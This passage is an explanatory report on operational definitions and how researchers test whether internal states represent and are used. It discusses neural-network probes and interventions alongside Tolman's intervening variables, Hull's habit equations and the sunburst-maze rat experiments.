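# Operational definitions and causal evidence for internal representations in psychology and neural networks

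## What do "operational definition", "internal representation" and "causal use" mean?

An internal representation is a state inside an animal or a machine that stands for something else, usually some part of its surroundings. Psychologists use the idea to explain behaviour that current stimuli don't explain. For example, when a rat at a fork in a maze turns towards food it can't see or smell, an observer might say that something in the rat stands for the food's location. Researchers make similar claims about artificial neural networks. They give a network the moves of a board game so far, the network outputs a next move, and the researchers say that some of the numbers inside it stand for the pieces on the board.

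Nobody directly observes one thing standing for another. A psychologist sees a turn to the left and a network researcher sees lists of numbers, so each has to say which observations would justify claiming that something is represented. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) review how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists have approached this problem, and acknowledge that no single concept of representation may suit even all of their own co-authors. They use "internal state" as a neutral term for whatever researchers measure inside a system. The term is useful because it lets researchers describe a finding before deciding whether to call it a representation.

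### Operational definitions

Psychologists of the 1930s tried to make such claims more rigorous by using operational definitions. An operational definition defines a concept by the procedures people use to produce or measure what it describes. The idea came from Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who studied very high pressures. His apparatus reached pressures at which every existing gauge broke down, so he had to devise new ways to measure pressure (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Operationalism*, 2009).

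Bridgman's other prompt was Einstein's theory of relativity. Physicists had assumed that whether two distant events happen at the same time doesn't depend on the observer. Einstein asked how anyone would tell. One procedure is to send a flash of light from each event to the midpoint between them and see whether the flashes arrive together. With a procedure like this, the answer depends on how the observer is moving. Bridgman (1927), in *The logic of modern physics*, concluded that physicists could have been ready for this discovery without any new experiment if they had examined what they did when they called two events simultaneous.

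Bridgman's standard example was length. He held that someone who can find the length of any object knows what length is, and that "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". He applied the same test to Newton's absolute time, which was supposed to flow evenly regardless of anything external. Every procedure for measuring time compares one process with another, so no procedure measures absolute time. Bridgman therefore called the notion meaningless, whereas earlier critics might have called it false.

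Taken strictly, Bridgman's rule means that each method of measurement defines a separate concept. A surveyor who lays a rod along a field and an astronomer who calculates a star's distance from angles or light are measuring two different kinds of length. Bridgman would let them use the same word if their results agreed wherever both methods could be applied, but only for convenience. The philosopher L. J. Russell objected in 1928 that this makes the agreement pointless. As Green (1992) reports the argument in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, if a rod and a triangulation measure two unrelated things, their agreement means no more than a thermometer in a patient's mouth and a ruler across the chest both reading 37. People care about the agreement because they think both methods measure the same property.

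Operationism had its greatest effect outside physics. Verhaegh's *Psychological operationisms at Harvard* traces its entry into psychology through a small group of Bridgman's colleagues. Edwin Boring had already written in the 1920s that intelligence is what the tests test. B. F. Skinner, then a graduate student, read Bridgman and in 1931 defined a reflex as an observed correlation between a stimulus and a response, leaving out older terms such as "involuntary". Boring taught Bridgman's book in a seminar in 1934. One of his students there, Stanley Smith Stevens, published two papers the next year that became the standard statement of operationism in psychology.

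Stevens required psychologists to define their concepts by operations that are public and that others can repeat. Bridgman had left open what all operations have in common, and Stevens answered that each reduces to an act of discrimination. Douglas McGregor, another member of the seminar, had illustrated this with a ruler. Calling an object ten centimetres long means that an observer, under stated conditions, can detect no difference in length between the object and ten centimetres of the scale. A person judging which of two tones is louder is also discriminating, so on this view psychological measurement needs no special faculty of looking inward.

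Hunger can be defined operationally. A psychologist cannot observe a rat's feeling of hunger, and may doubt that it has one, but can take away its food and record the time. Tolman, whose experiments with rats in mazes made him one of the best-known operationists, defined hunger as the time since the last feeding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he did not deny that hunger is also a feeling. He needed a variable he could control, and another laboratory could replicate the condition by keeping its own rats without food for the same number of hours.

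Hunger raises the same problem that Russell saw in length. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's extract from *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28*, Skinner points out that "I am hungry" might mean that the speaker has not eaten for a long time, that food makes the speaker's mouth water, or that the speaker is about to eat a great deal. These are all reasonable readings, but they differ in meaning. Suppose a sick rat has gone a day without food and ignores a full dish. It is hungry if hunger is defined by time since eating, but not if hunger is defined by whether the rat eats when given food. A strict operationist sees no conflict, because the two definitions pick out different concepts. Most psychologists would say that one of the measures has gone wrong, which assumes that both were supposed to measure the same state.

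Green's main complaint is that psychologists' operational definitions bring back the unobservable entity they were meant to remove. Bridgman wanted operations to replace suspect concepts, whereas psychologists took blood pressure or loudness of voice as signs of an anger that they still believed to be there. Bridgman disliked what had become of his proposal, and in 1953 he told a symposium that he had "created a Frankenstein". He thought much of science was irreducibly private, while Stevens and the behaviourists wanted everything to be public.

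A milder reading survives the objections better. Feest (2025), in *Operationism in Psychology*, argues that the psychologists' debate was about experimental practice rather than a philosophical theory of meaning. On this reading, an operational definition is a tool that fixes which observations a researcher will count as signs of the thing under study, and the researcher can revise it later. Researchers can also ask whether a measure is a good one. The strict reading rules this out, because if "hunger" only means hours without food, nobody can sensibly ask whether those hours are a good measure of hunger. The same question arises for every instrument meant to detect a representation.

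### Networks, activations, probes and interventions

An artificial neural network is a long calculation containing a great many adjustable numbers. Its input, such as a picture, a text or a list of moves, is represented as numbers. The calculation runs in stages, called layers. Each layer works on the results of earlier ones, and the last produces the output. In a language model, the output is a score for every token that might come next. An automatic procedure called training sets the adjustable numbers by changing them slightly, over a huge number of examples, until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Because engineers don't choose these numbers by hand, they can write down the whole calculation and still be unable to say what any part of it is for.

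Activations are the numbers the network computes at an intermediate stage for a given input. They change with the input, while the adjustable numbers stay fixed after training. Recording activations is like recording from nerve cells, except that researchers can record every activation exactly and rerun the same input as often as they like.

A probe is a separate predictor that a researcher trains to recover a chosen property from the activations. Suppose the property is whether a certain square of the board holds a black piece. The researcher runs the network on many games, stores the activations, records what is on the square in each game, and trains the probe to predict this from the activations. The researcher then tests the probe on games that were not used in training. If it predicts well on those games, the property is decodable from the activations. Many probes are linear, which means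 roughly that they compute a weighted sum of the activations and base their prediction on the total. The probe's output is never fed back into the network, so it does not affect what the network computes.

In an intervention, the researcher changes some activations while the network is running, lets the rest of the calculation proceed from the changed values, and compares the output with what the network would have produced undisturbed. If certain activations are the network's record of the square, then changing them from "black" to "white" should yield a next move that suits the altered board. Neuroscientists have long done the equivalent with brains. Baker and colleagues describe a case in which a monkey watches a field of moving dots and judges which way they drift overall. Cells in a brain region called MT carry information about the direction, and experimenters change the monkey's judgements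 by acting directly on MT.

### Present, usable, used

A claim that some state represents some fact can mean at least three things, and the evidence for them differs.

The weakest claim is that information about a fact is *present* in a state, meaning that someone who knew the state could guess the fact better than chance. In this sense, a person's heart rate carries information about their excitement, and green leaves carry information about past sunlight. Any network layer that responds to its input at all carries some information about that input.

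A stronger claim is that the information is *usable*, meaning that it is in a form some later process could take up. Baker and colleagues give the eye as an example. The signals that leave the retina contain what is needed to tell a cat from a dog, since the brain has little other information to use, but no simple readout of those signals will sort cats from dogs. Several further stages of processing have to rearrange them first. Those stages make the information about the animal more accessible, though they cannot add to it and may lose some. Usability is relative to a user, as with an encrypted file that only someone with the key can read. When researchers choose a linear probe, they assume that the user, such as the later layers of a network or the next region of a brain, can do about as much as a weighted sum.

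The strongest claim is that the information is *used*, meaning that the state carrying it affects behaviour or other internal processes. In the dot experiment, states in many parts of the monkey's nervous system carry potentially relevant information about the movement of single dots or clusters, but only some of those states may contribute to the final judgement.

(Baker and colleagues add a further consideration, whether the information is relevant to the system's goals. It depends a good deal on how the observer describes the task. The texture of a maze's walls is useless to a rat running for food and valuable to a rat looking for a place to climb out.)

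The three claims are easier to tell apart in a heated room than in a brain. In this example, the room has a thermometer on the wall and a radiator that a clock turns on at six in the morning and off at ten. The height of the liquid in the thermometer follows the air temperature, so information about the temperature is present. The tube has a scale in degrees that a person or a simple light sensor could read, so the information is also usable. If the maker had left off the scale and scrambled the readings with a secret code, the information would still be present, but no one without the code could use it. The heating doesn't use the information in either case, because the radiator would go on and off at the same hours if someone took the thermometer down.

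An observer who only watched could easily miss this. On most mornings the thermometer rises after six and falls after ten, so its reading predicts fairly well whether the radiator has been on. This correlation arises because the radiator warms the thermometer. To find out whether the heating depends on the reading, the observer has to change the reading and see whether the heating changes too. Warming the bulb with a hand does not make the radiator shut off early, but moving the hands of the clock forward changes the heating at once.

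Suppose now that an electrician replaces the clock with a thermostat that cuts the heat when the thermometer reads above twenty degrees. A warm hand on the thermometer now turns the radiator off, which is how the radiator should respond if the reading means "warm". A hammer blow to the thermometer might also stop the radiator, by shorting a wire, but that would show only that the two are connected. In this report, *causal use* means that a system's output depends on an internal state in the way that the state's supposed content predicts.

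Causal use can also be partial. If the electrician leaves the clock controlling the radiator but adds a frost alarm that turns it on below five degrees, the thermometer reading affects the radiator only below that temperature. A state that an observer can decode but that plays no causal part in the response to the situation at hand is an inert representation, so the reading is inert on most days of the year. An experimenter who tested it only in May would correctly find that it had no effect then, but would miss its effect in a hard winter.

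Evidence that an internal state is used does not always establish its format or what it represents. Baker and colleagues mention research on frogs that found the neural states on which catching prey depends, but people still argue about the format of those states and exactly what they stand for.

A successful probe is evidence that information is present and, if the probe is simple enough, that it is usable. Many researchers also assume that relevant, easily decoded information is probably used. Baker and colleagues call this assumption reasonable but not always justified, and they cite evidence that some information decodable from brains has no effect on behaviour. A strict operationist could settle the matter by defining "represents the board" as "a probe can recover the board". By that definition, the thermometer in the clock-driven room represents the temperature, but saying so does not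 help explain why the radiator comes on. Philosophers have proposed some criteria for representation that require use and others that do not. Psychologists and network researchers both have to decide whether finding information inside a system is evidence of a representation when nobody has shown that the system uses it.

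## How did Tolman define states he could not observe?

Tolman wanted to describe rats as wanting and expecting things, though he could observe only what he did to them and how they behaved. Between 1932 and 1938 he worked out how to define each of these terms as a link between the experimenter's conditions and the animal's behaviour.

### Introspection and muscle twitches

When Tolman was a graduate student at Harvard, Hugo Münsterberg, who supervised the research there, told the laboratory several times that the method of psychology was introspection, in which people observe and report their own experience. Yet most of the laboratory's projects measured something else. Tolman's dissertation measured how well people learned and relearned nonsense syllables while smelling pleasant or unpleasant odours. The students also wrote down what their subjects said about their experience, but in an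 autobiography reprinted in Ritchie's *Edward Chace Tolman* (1964), Tolman recalls that none of them could make much use of these notes when they wrote up their results. He worried that he was not practising the method of his own science, and was relieved to come across John B. Watson, who argued that psychologists should measure behaviour instead.

In *Psychology versus Immediate Experience*, Tolman (1935) leaves the description of experience to the arts and metaphysics. On this view, saying that a light looks red is an act, and a psychologist can look for its causes as with any other act. The redness as the person experiences it does not appear in psychology's laws. Tolman applies this even to psychologists studying themselves, so being unable to describe what they feel does not make rats worse subjects than people.

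Tolman accepted Watson's method but not his units of analysis. Watson explained behaviour by connections between single stimuli and single responses, which he described in physical detail as events in sense organs, muscles and glands. Tolman called this "muscle-twitchism". A rat that runs to a food box and a lame rat that hobbles there use their muscles differently, but for most purposes they have done the same thing. Tolman therefore defined a response by how it changes the animal's relation to its surroundings, and a stimulus by the object or situation the animal meets, such as a door or a fork in the path. He called behaviour described at this level "molar" and the underlying physiological events "molecular". He also doubted that rats learn each connection separately, and thought that a rat running a maze must be learning its layout.

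Watson's physiology also bothered Tolman. *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* (Delmore, 2025) says that Watson denied that the brain starts any process of its own, and held that even thoughts are responses to movements in the muscles of speech. Tolman complained in 1932 of "premature neurologizing". Ritchie explains in a note to the autobiography that Tolman did not think physiology irrelevant, but denied that psychologists must begin with beliefs about internal events to understand behaviour.

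Tolman shared Watson's dislike of Edward Thorndike's Law of Effect, which stated that satisfying rewards are necessary to strengthen habits. He objected that Thorndike made reward too mechanical, as if someone squirted pleasantness at the animal after it reached the food and this somehow stamped in whatever it had just done. Tolman thought the animal learned because it had got something it wanted, so he needed an objective way to talk about wanting.

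Tolman borrowed a definition of purpose from Ralph Barton Perry, who had taught him at Harvard. Thorndike had shut cats in boxes that they could open by working a catch. A cat keeps trying until it gets out, and on later occasions it gets out with less fumbling. Perry called the first feature persistence and the second docility, in the old sense of being teachable. Under this definition, saying that the cat is trying to get out describes this pattern in its behaviour and doesn't require guessing what the cat feels.

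### From purposes to intervening variables

Tolman built a system on this idea in *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932). A rat that has learned a maze has what he called a "sign-gestalt-expectation", meaning that it expects to reach the food if it goes through a particular door. It also has a "means-end-readiness", a general disposition to treat doors of that type as ways to food, which it carries into new mazes.

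Tolman was less clear about where such states belonged among the causes of behaviour. In 1932 he called them "immanent determinants", but he later said he had only a vague sense of what he meant. An experimenter can plot an animal's behaviour against its surroundings and its bodily needs, and Tolman felt that the animal's purposes and knowledge were somehow facts about the shapes of the resulting curves. If a rat runs faster the longer it has gone without food, and does so only in mazes that have food at the end, then on this view its wanting food would consist in that relationship.

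Tolman had not yet read Bridgman when he wrote the book, though he later said he had been groping for operational concepts. By 1935 he was citing *The Logic of Modern Physics*. Smith (1983) similarly argues in *Behaviorism and Logical Positivism* that Tolman, Clark Hull and Skinner had real contact with the logical positivists but agreed with them only where they had already reached the same view on their own. These philosophers counted a statement as meaningful only if it was true by logic or could be verified by observation.

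Tolman then divided the curve into stages. "Operational behaviorism and current trends in psychology" (1936) places intervening variables between the conditions and the animal's behaviour. The conditions are the stimuli and the animal's bodily needs, heredity, age and past training. The intervening variables depend on these conditions, and the behaviour depends on the intervening variables. Tolman asked how an experimenter could measure such a variable, and how several of them interact to produce a single piece of behaviour.

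### The choice point

Tolman gave a fuller version in "The determiners of behavior at a choice point" (1938), a presidential address in which he used the scheme to sort the more important rat experiments up to that time. A choice point is a place in a maze where a rat can go left or right. Tolman reduced what happens there to one number, the behaviour ratio:

behaviour ratio = left turns ÷ (left turns + right turns)

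If a group of rats turns left on 70 runs out of 100, the ratio is 0.7. It depends on everything the experimenter has arranged, and Tolman wrote f1 for the complete function that leads from these conditions to the ratio. In words, it is

behaviour ratio = f1(feeding schedule, goal object, stimuli, movements required, earlier runs, layout of the maze)

The symbol f1 only names the rule that turns the conditions into a ratio, and nobody knew what that rule was. Heredity, age and past training also matter, but an experimenter can keep them roughly constant by using similar rats.

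Tolman proposed replacing this one unknown function with several simpler ones. *Edward Tolman*, a teaching page from the University of Texas at El Paso, lists his six intervening variables and links each to something the experimenter can change.

| What the experimenter changes | Intervening variable |
|---|---|
| Feeding schedule, such as hours without food | Demand, for example for food |
| Goal object, such as food or water | Appetite for that goal |
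| Stimuli in the maze | Differentiation, or telling the stimuli apart |
| Movements the maze requires | Motor skill |
| Earlier runs through the maze | Hypothesis, or what the rat expects |
| Layout of the maze | Bias towards one side |

In the first step, each condition fixes its own variable. With f2 for the function in the first row,

demand = f2(feeding schedule)

and the other five rows have similar functions. In the second step, a function that Tolman called f3 leads from the variables to the behaviour:

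behaviour ratio = f3(demand, appetite, differentiation, motor skill, hypothesis, bias)

The two steps together must give the same result as f1. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) quote Tolman's statement that "A theory, as I shall conceive it, is a set of intervening variables". The theorist chooses the variables because they break f1 into manageable parts, and another theorist may choose different ones. Tolman gave a second example by inserting one of Hull's diagrams, a chain of small internal stimuli and responses, between the conditions and the behaviour ratio.

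Historians disagree about whether Tolman thought anything in the rat corresponded to its demand. Delmore reads Tolman's intervening variables as tools for prediction, and quotes him in 1959 describing his account of what happens in between as "merely an aid to thinking". Amundson (1983), in *E. C. Tolman and the Intervening Variable*, argues that Tolman was a realist whom both behaviourists and their opponents have misread. Tolman's autobiography describes the variables as "hypothesized states or processes", which seems to fit Amundson's reading better. The experiments that define demand are the same on either reading.

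### Defining one variable at a time

An experimenter defines one variable by changing the condition that goes with it and holding the other conditions constant. For demand, all the rats run the same maze for the same food after the same amount of practice, and differ only in how long they have gone without eating. Any systematic difference between their behaviour ratios must come from the feeding schedule. In Tolman's scheme the schedule acts only through demand, so the experimenter can use the ratios in this standard maze as a scale for demand.

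In principle, the same procedure should work for the other variables. To define differentiation, an experimenter would keep the rats equally hungry and practised, and vary how much two paths differ. Tolman's 1935 paper cites an experiment of this kind, J. G. Yoshioka's study of how well white rats discriminate distances in a maze. To define hypothesis, the experimenter would vary how often the rats had run the maze before.

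The numbers in this example are invented. A psychologist trains rats in a T-shaped maze with food at the end of the left arm and nothing at the end of the right. After equal practice, rats that have gone 4 hours without food turn left on 60 of 100 runs, rats at 12 hours on 70, and rats at 24 hours on 80. A rat with no preference would turn left about 50 times. The psychologist measures demand as the number of left turns above 50, so demand is 10 at 4 hours, 20 at 12 hours and 30 at 24 hours.

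The psychologist now builds a different maze, with longer passages and the food on the right, and gives the rats only a few practice runs. One group, after 12 hours without food, chooses the food side on 60 runs out of 100. Their demand is still 20, because the feeding schedule fixes it, but it now produces only 10 extra turns towards the food. If f3 is a simple multiplication, each unit of demand has half the effect it had in the old maze. The psychologist can therefore predict that rats at 4 hours without food will choose the food side 55 times out of 100, and rats at 24 hours 65 times.

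Unlike a count of hours without food, demand also lets the psychologist test a new feeding schedule in only one maze and predict the rats' choices in another. Suppose rats kept on half rations for a week turn left 70 times in the standard maze. Their demand is 20, the same as that of rats that have gone 12 hours without food, so they should also choose the food side 60 times in the new maze. This prediction assumes that the feeding schedule affects the rats' choices only through demand. If they choose the food side 80 times, half rations must be affecting their choices in some other way, and a single variable isn't enough.

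### Hull's anchors

Clark Hull, Tolman's main rival, adopted the intervening variable and gave a stricter rule for using it. In *Principles of Behavior* (1943) he wrote that a theorist can safely use such a variable when it is "securely anchored to observables on both sides", meaning the conditions on one side and the behaviour on the other. Tolman's approach was looser, and his autobiography describes the variables as partly defined by their relations either to the conditions or to the behaviour.

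With both anchors, a psychologist can work out a rat's demand for food from its feeding schedule, use it to predict a choice, and find out if the prediction is wrong. If demand is tied only to hours without food, the definition doesn't specify what a rat with a high demand will do, so no behaviour can count against the claim that it has one. Even a sick rat that ignores a full dish can be called "hungry". If demand is tied only to eating, a psychologist can explain a rat's meal by its demand for food, but the only evidence for the demand is that the rat ate.

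Hull's own variables show what the anchoring involves in practice. He used "habit strength" for how firmly an animal has learned to make a certain response in a certain situation, and he wrote it as

sHr = M × (1 − e^(−kw)) × e^(−jt) × e^(−ut′) × (1 − e^(−iN))

Here sHr is the habit strength. The experimenter controls the size of the reward (w), the delay before the reward (t), the time between the stimulus and the response (t′), and the number of rewarded trials (N). M is the highest value that habit strength can reach, k, j, u and i are constants fitted to the data, and e is about 2.718. Every factor after M lies between 0 and 1. The last factor is 0 before any rewarded trials, rises quickly over the first few, and then levels off towards 1. The delay factor is 1 when the reward is immediate and shrinks as the delay grows, so a late reward leaves a weaker habit.

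The equation relates habit strength to the four conditions. If the animal's drive and everything else stay constant, the measured strength of the response should increase linearly with habit strength. An experimenter can therefore test the whole claim without observing a habit, by checking whether responses depend on the four conditions as the equation predicts.

Hull held that a later variable in his chain, reaction potential, determines how quickly an animal responds, how likely it is to respond, and how long it keeps responding after the rewards stop. MacCorquodale and Meehl point out that this is a factual claim, even though it looks like a set of definitions. If one number fixes all three measures, their averages must rise and fall together perfectly, apart from errors of measurement. In 1948 they thought it remained to be seen whether the facts would support Hull.

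They also thought Hull's rule was too strict to apply to every scientific concept, because many concepts in physics, such as the electron, wouldn't meet it, although Tolman's concept of demand does.

### Was the task endless?

Tolman introduced the variables to save work. He argued that to find f1 directly, an experimenter would have to establish the effects of every combination of conditions, a "humanly endless task". The arithmetic seems to support him. Six conditions with ten settings each give a million combinations, and each combination needs its own group of rats. Six separate experiments with ten groups each need only sixty groups.

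MacCorquodale and Meehl did not find the argument very convincing. Nobody can test every value of a continuous quantity, whether the experiment involves one condition or six. An experimenter who has tested rats at 4, 12 and 24 hours without food draws a curve through the results and assumes that it holds at 13 hours. An experimenter who uses intervening variables still has to find out whether f3 is correct. The separate experiments show what each condition does while the others stay the same. To learn how the variables combine, the experimenter has to change several conditions together and check the prediction.

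In the example of the invented rats, the psychologist assumed that the new maze halves the effect of demand, but it might instead reduce the number of turns towards the food by ten, whatever the demand. We can't distinguish these rules using the group at 12 hours, because both predict 60 turns.

| Hours without food | Demand | Turns to food in standard maze | New maze, if it halves the effect | New maze, if it takes away ten turns |
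|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| 12 | 20 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| 24 | 30 | 80 | 65 | 70 |

The psychologist has to run the hungrier or the less hungry rats in the new maze, because no amount of further work in the standard one would help.

Hull was in the same position. In his book, he treated each factor in the equation for habit strength as a law that experimenters could test by changing one condition and holding the others constant. He then assumed that the factors would multiply when all four conditions varied, and acknowledged that this needed checking. Perin and Williams, whose work Hull used, had begun such combined tests by varying both the number of rewarded trials and the hours without food. MacCorquodale and Meehl cite their work as an example of the testing needed, in which experimenters try several of the infinitely many combinations until the law seems safe by ordinary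 scientific standards.

Their reply is correct, but Tolman could still avoid much of the testing. An experimenter with a definite rule to test doesn't need a million groups of rats. A few dozen may be enough, if they are tested at the combinations of conditions where the rule and its rivals predict different results. This works only if the conditions combine in some fairly simple way, and naming demand doesn't make them do so. MacCorquodale and Meehl were happy to keep such names for convenience, since it is easier to talk about a rat's drive than about the part of an equation that contains the hours since the rat last ate its fill.

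Holding the other conditions constant can also hide an effect. UTEP describes experiments in which rats wandered through a maze for several days without a reward at the end. When the experimenters began to reward them, the rats mastered the maze almost at once. A psychologist who tried to define "hypothesis" by varying the number of earlier runs, with the goal box always empty, would have seen little improvement and might have concluded that the rats had learned nothing.

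## Did Tolman's rats use a map?

Tolman based one of his main arguments on rats that wandered through an empty maze and then mastered it once they found food there. He presented this argument and several others in a 1947 lecture, which he published the next year as "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men". He used the term "cognitive map" for what a rat learns about where things are, as opposed to a chain of responses. He needed rats that did something a chain of learned responses could not explain, whether or not he thought of a map as a real state of the rat.

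### Learning without food

Hugh Blodgett reported the first of these experiments in 1929. He ran hungry rats once a day through a maze of six units, each with a blind alley. One group found food at the end from the first day, another from the third day and another from the seventh. Before the maze held food for them, Blodgett fed the rats in the later groups in their home cages some time after each run. These rats improved little while the end of the maze was empty, but soon after they first found food there, they made far fewer errors. Blodgett called this latent learning, which is learning that doesn't show in behaviour until the animal has a reason to use it.

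In 1930, Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of rats in a longer maze of 14 units. One group never found food in the maze, one found it every day, and the test group found it only from the eleventh day on. By the twelfth day, the test group was making about as few errors as the group that had found food every day.

These experiments challenged Thorndike's Law of Effect. The conflict is especially sharp with Hull's later equation for habit strength, which gives a value of zero until the first rewarded trial. Under this equation, a rat that has run for ten days without food has no habit. After its first meal in the maze, it should perform like a rat that has had one rewarded run, but Tolman and Honzik's rats performed like rats that had had eleven rewarded runs.

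A defender of Hull could say that the early runs were rewarded, because a rat may like being lifted out of a maze. The number of rewarded trials would then have grown from the first day, though the rewards would have been small. If the equation uses the size of the latest reward, habit strength would jump when food appears. But this defence allows almost anything that happens at the end of a run to count as a reward.

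Even without that defence, latent learning is weak evidence for a map. A rat could learn, without any food, that turning left at the third junction leads onwards and turning right leads to a dead end. A list of such facts would let it run the maze well as soon as it wanted to, even if the list didn't include where the food box is in the room. Watson, who also rejected the Law of Effect, could have accepted that rats form connections without rewards.

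Kenneth Spence, an ally of Hull, and Ronald Lippitt ran a simpler test at the University of Iowa. They put food at the end of one arm of a Y-shaped maze and water at the end of the other, then trained rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty to run the maze. After each run they put the rat in a cage with other rats, so both arms led to the same mild reward. They then made some rats hungry and others thirsty. On the first test run, the hungry rats tended to go to the food and the thirsty rats to the water.

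This result is hard to explain by the strength of responses alone. The rats had turned both ways equally often and for the same reward, so neither turn should have been stronger. They must have learned something about what was at the end of each arm. Hull's followers could still appeal to his chains of small internal stimuli and responses. If the sight of food sets off slight chewing movements, the rat may come to make them on entering the food arm, and hunger may make them more effective. The result was also fragile. In a study published in 1946, Spence and Lippitt trained thirsty rats with water on one side and food on the other. When they made the rats hungry instead of thirsty, the rats kept going to the water.

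### The sunburst maze

A rat with a map should be able to take a route it has never used. Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish tested this in 1946 with what became known as the sunburst maze. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reconstructs the procedure and reviews the attempts to repeat it. In training, 56 female rats learned to cross a round table, enter a short walled alley on the far side, and follow a runway that turned left, then right, then right again to a food box. A desk lamp behind the food shone along the last stretch of the runway and was the only light in the room. Each rat made five full runs.

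For the test, the experimenters removed the runway and the food box, blocked the alley, and attached 18 new paths radiating from the table. Path 6 ended close to where the food had been. A rat that had only learned to run in the direction of the alley should have taken path 9 or 10, which lay on either side of it.

Three of the 56 rats chose no path within the six minutes allowed. Of the other 53, 19 (36%) ran to the end of path 6. Kim (2022) reports in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* that only 9.5% took path 9 or path 10. Nine rats took path 1, at the far right edge of the table, and only a few took each of the other paths. Tolman's team concluded that the rats on path 6 had learned where the food was, and thought the rest would also have chosen path 6 with more training.

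The scoring was peculiar, though, in that the experimenters ignored choices of the six paths on the left, which were short because the room was too small. If a rat ran down one of these paths, it got a second choice, and they counted that instead. This left 12 paths, most of them on the side where the food had been. If the 53 rats had chosen among the 12 at random, about 4 would have taken path 6, so the 19 that took it are still far too many to be explained by luck.

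The rats were also slow. They all tried the blocked alley first, and they took about three and a half minutes on average to settle on a path, with none taking less than 85 seconds. Duvelle and Grieves find this hard to reconcile with a well-formed map that guides the rat quickly to the goal. It may be weaker evidence than they suggest, since even a rat with an excellent map might well hesitate after most of the maze had been replaced overnight.

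### The lamp

Delmore points out that the lamp marked the food's location in training and was still there in the test, so the rats could have solved the problem by walking towards the light, without storing anything about the layout of the room.

Tolman's team anticipated this objection. The lamp's reflector pointed down the last stretch of the runway, so the rats saw it head-on in training but from about 50 degrees to the side on path 6. If they treated these two views as alike, they should also have favoured paths 5 and 7, where the lamp looked much the same as it did from path 6. But only 4% chose path 5 and 6% chose path 7.

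This reply is also a problem for the map explanation. The paths were only 10 degrees apart, and paths 5 and 7 also led close to the food. Gentry, Brown and Kaplan argued in 1947 that a rat guided by a map should sometimes choose a neighbouring path by mistake, so the choices should cluster around path 6. Duvelle and Grieves similarly argue that if a rat finds its way by adding up its own movements, small errors in the sum should spread its choices across neighbouring paths. A narrow peak at path 6 is surprising on any of these accounts.

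Some unrecorded feature of the room may have drawn the rats to that path. A year later, in Tolman's laboratory, Ritchie found that rats in another maze were steering by their home cages, which stood in the same room. Their performance changed dramatically when he removed the cages. The sunburst paper doesn't mention where the cages were.

Other experimenters moved the lamp to test whether the rats were heading for it. Gentry, Brown and Kaplan copied the maze and put the lamp on the opposite side for the test, and Birch and Korn did much the same in 1958. The rats did not follow the light in either study. Gentry, Brown and Lee (1948) trained 80 rats in a maze with eight choice points until the rats averaged 0.35 errors per run. In the test, one path led straight to the lamp and the place where the food had been. Only 5% of the rats took it, while 52.5% took one of the two paths beside the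 blocked route, even though those paths led away from the lamp and the food's former location.

Duvelle and Grieves conclude that the lamp probably did not act as a beacon for rats. But the rats in these later studies did not take the shortcut, so the studies can't explain why Tolman's rats did. Testing the beacon explanation would have required moving the lamp for rats that reliably chose path 6, and no laboratory had such rats. Delmore is therefore right that the 1946 result does not require a map, even though the evidence for his alternative is poor.

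### Attempts to repeat the result

Gentry, Brown and Kaplan followed the original training exactly, and none of their rats chose path 6. They also gave some rats nine extra runs to test Tolman's suggestion that more training would help. Kim lists the choices path by path.

| Subjects | Shortcut (path 6) | Beside the blocked alley (paths 9 and 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Tolman's rats | 36% | 9.5% |
| Gentry's rats, same training | 0% | 37.5% |
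| Gentry's rats, nine extra runs | 0% | 30% |
| People in a virtual maze, no lamp | 5% | 35% |

Birch and Korn kept the short paths on the left, in case these had made the difference. In one group, only 7 of the 12 rats chose a path within the time limit, and none of the 7 chose path 5, 6 or 7. Twenty more training runs did not lead the rats to take the shortcut.

Duvelle and Grieves count 47 experiments in 13 published studies, including the original. The subjects favoured the shortcut in 17% of the experiments. This figure is generous because the reviewers counted ties between the shortcut and another type of path as preferences for the shortcut. The subjects favoured a path beside the blocked route in 32% of the experiments and showed no preference in 26%. In the rest, they preferred an outermost path, a path towards a light, or a path they had no obvious reason to choose.

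Most of the successes are doubtful too. In Harley's (1979) maze, 12 of 17 rats took the shortcut, but it was also one of the two paths beside the blocked route. In a second experiment only 15 of 34 rats took it, and most of the others took the path on the other side of the blocked route. Young and colleagues (1967) enclosed their maze and lit it from within so the rats couldn't steer by anything in the room, and the rats still favoured the side where the food had been. But the training route had two right turns and only one left turn. The preference disappeared when the experimenters added another left turn, so the rats seem to have learned a bias towards turning right.

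Kim concludes that the sunburst results fit stimulus-response theory better than maps. Choosing the paths beside the blocked alley does look like repeating an old response as closely as possible. But Gentry, Brown and Kaplan found that untrained rats, which had no old response to repeat, also preferred those paths. Duvelle and Grieves compared results across experiments and found that the direction of the first turn in training made no difference to which of the two paths the animals chose.

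The psychologist David Olton suggested that the rats were trying to rejoin the familiar route beyond the block, which would lead them to try the nearest paths first. If so, they should have preferred whichever neighbouring path was more likely to meet the old route. Duvelle and Grieves checked this across the experiments and found no such preference.

Rats with a map could still have failed some of these tests. They first encountered the sunburst of paths during the test, and rats in a strange place often explore or freeze. They could also see that the food box was gone, so even a rat that knew exactly where it had been had little reason to go there.

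Experiments with people make this point more clearly. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, built a virtual copy of the maze and tested three groups of 20 people. With a light fixed above the goal, four people took the shortcut, more than took any other path. With even lighting and no lamp, only one person took it. When the experimenters moved the light to the other side for the test, three people followed it. Afterwards, participants were placed at the choice point and asked to point to the goal. Duvelle and Grieves report that the group that had taken the shortcut most often pointed no more accurately than the others. Participants also drew reasonably accurate plans of the maze, regardless of how they had done in the test.

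So these people knew roughly where the goal was but mostly didn't use that knowledge when they chose a path. Experimenters can't ask a rat to draw a plan. If it chooses path 9, they can't tell from that choice alone whether it lacks a map or has one and is doing something other than following it.

### Starting from the other side

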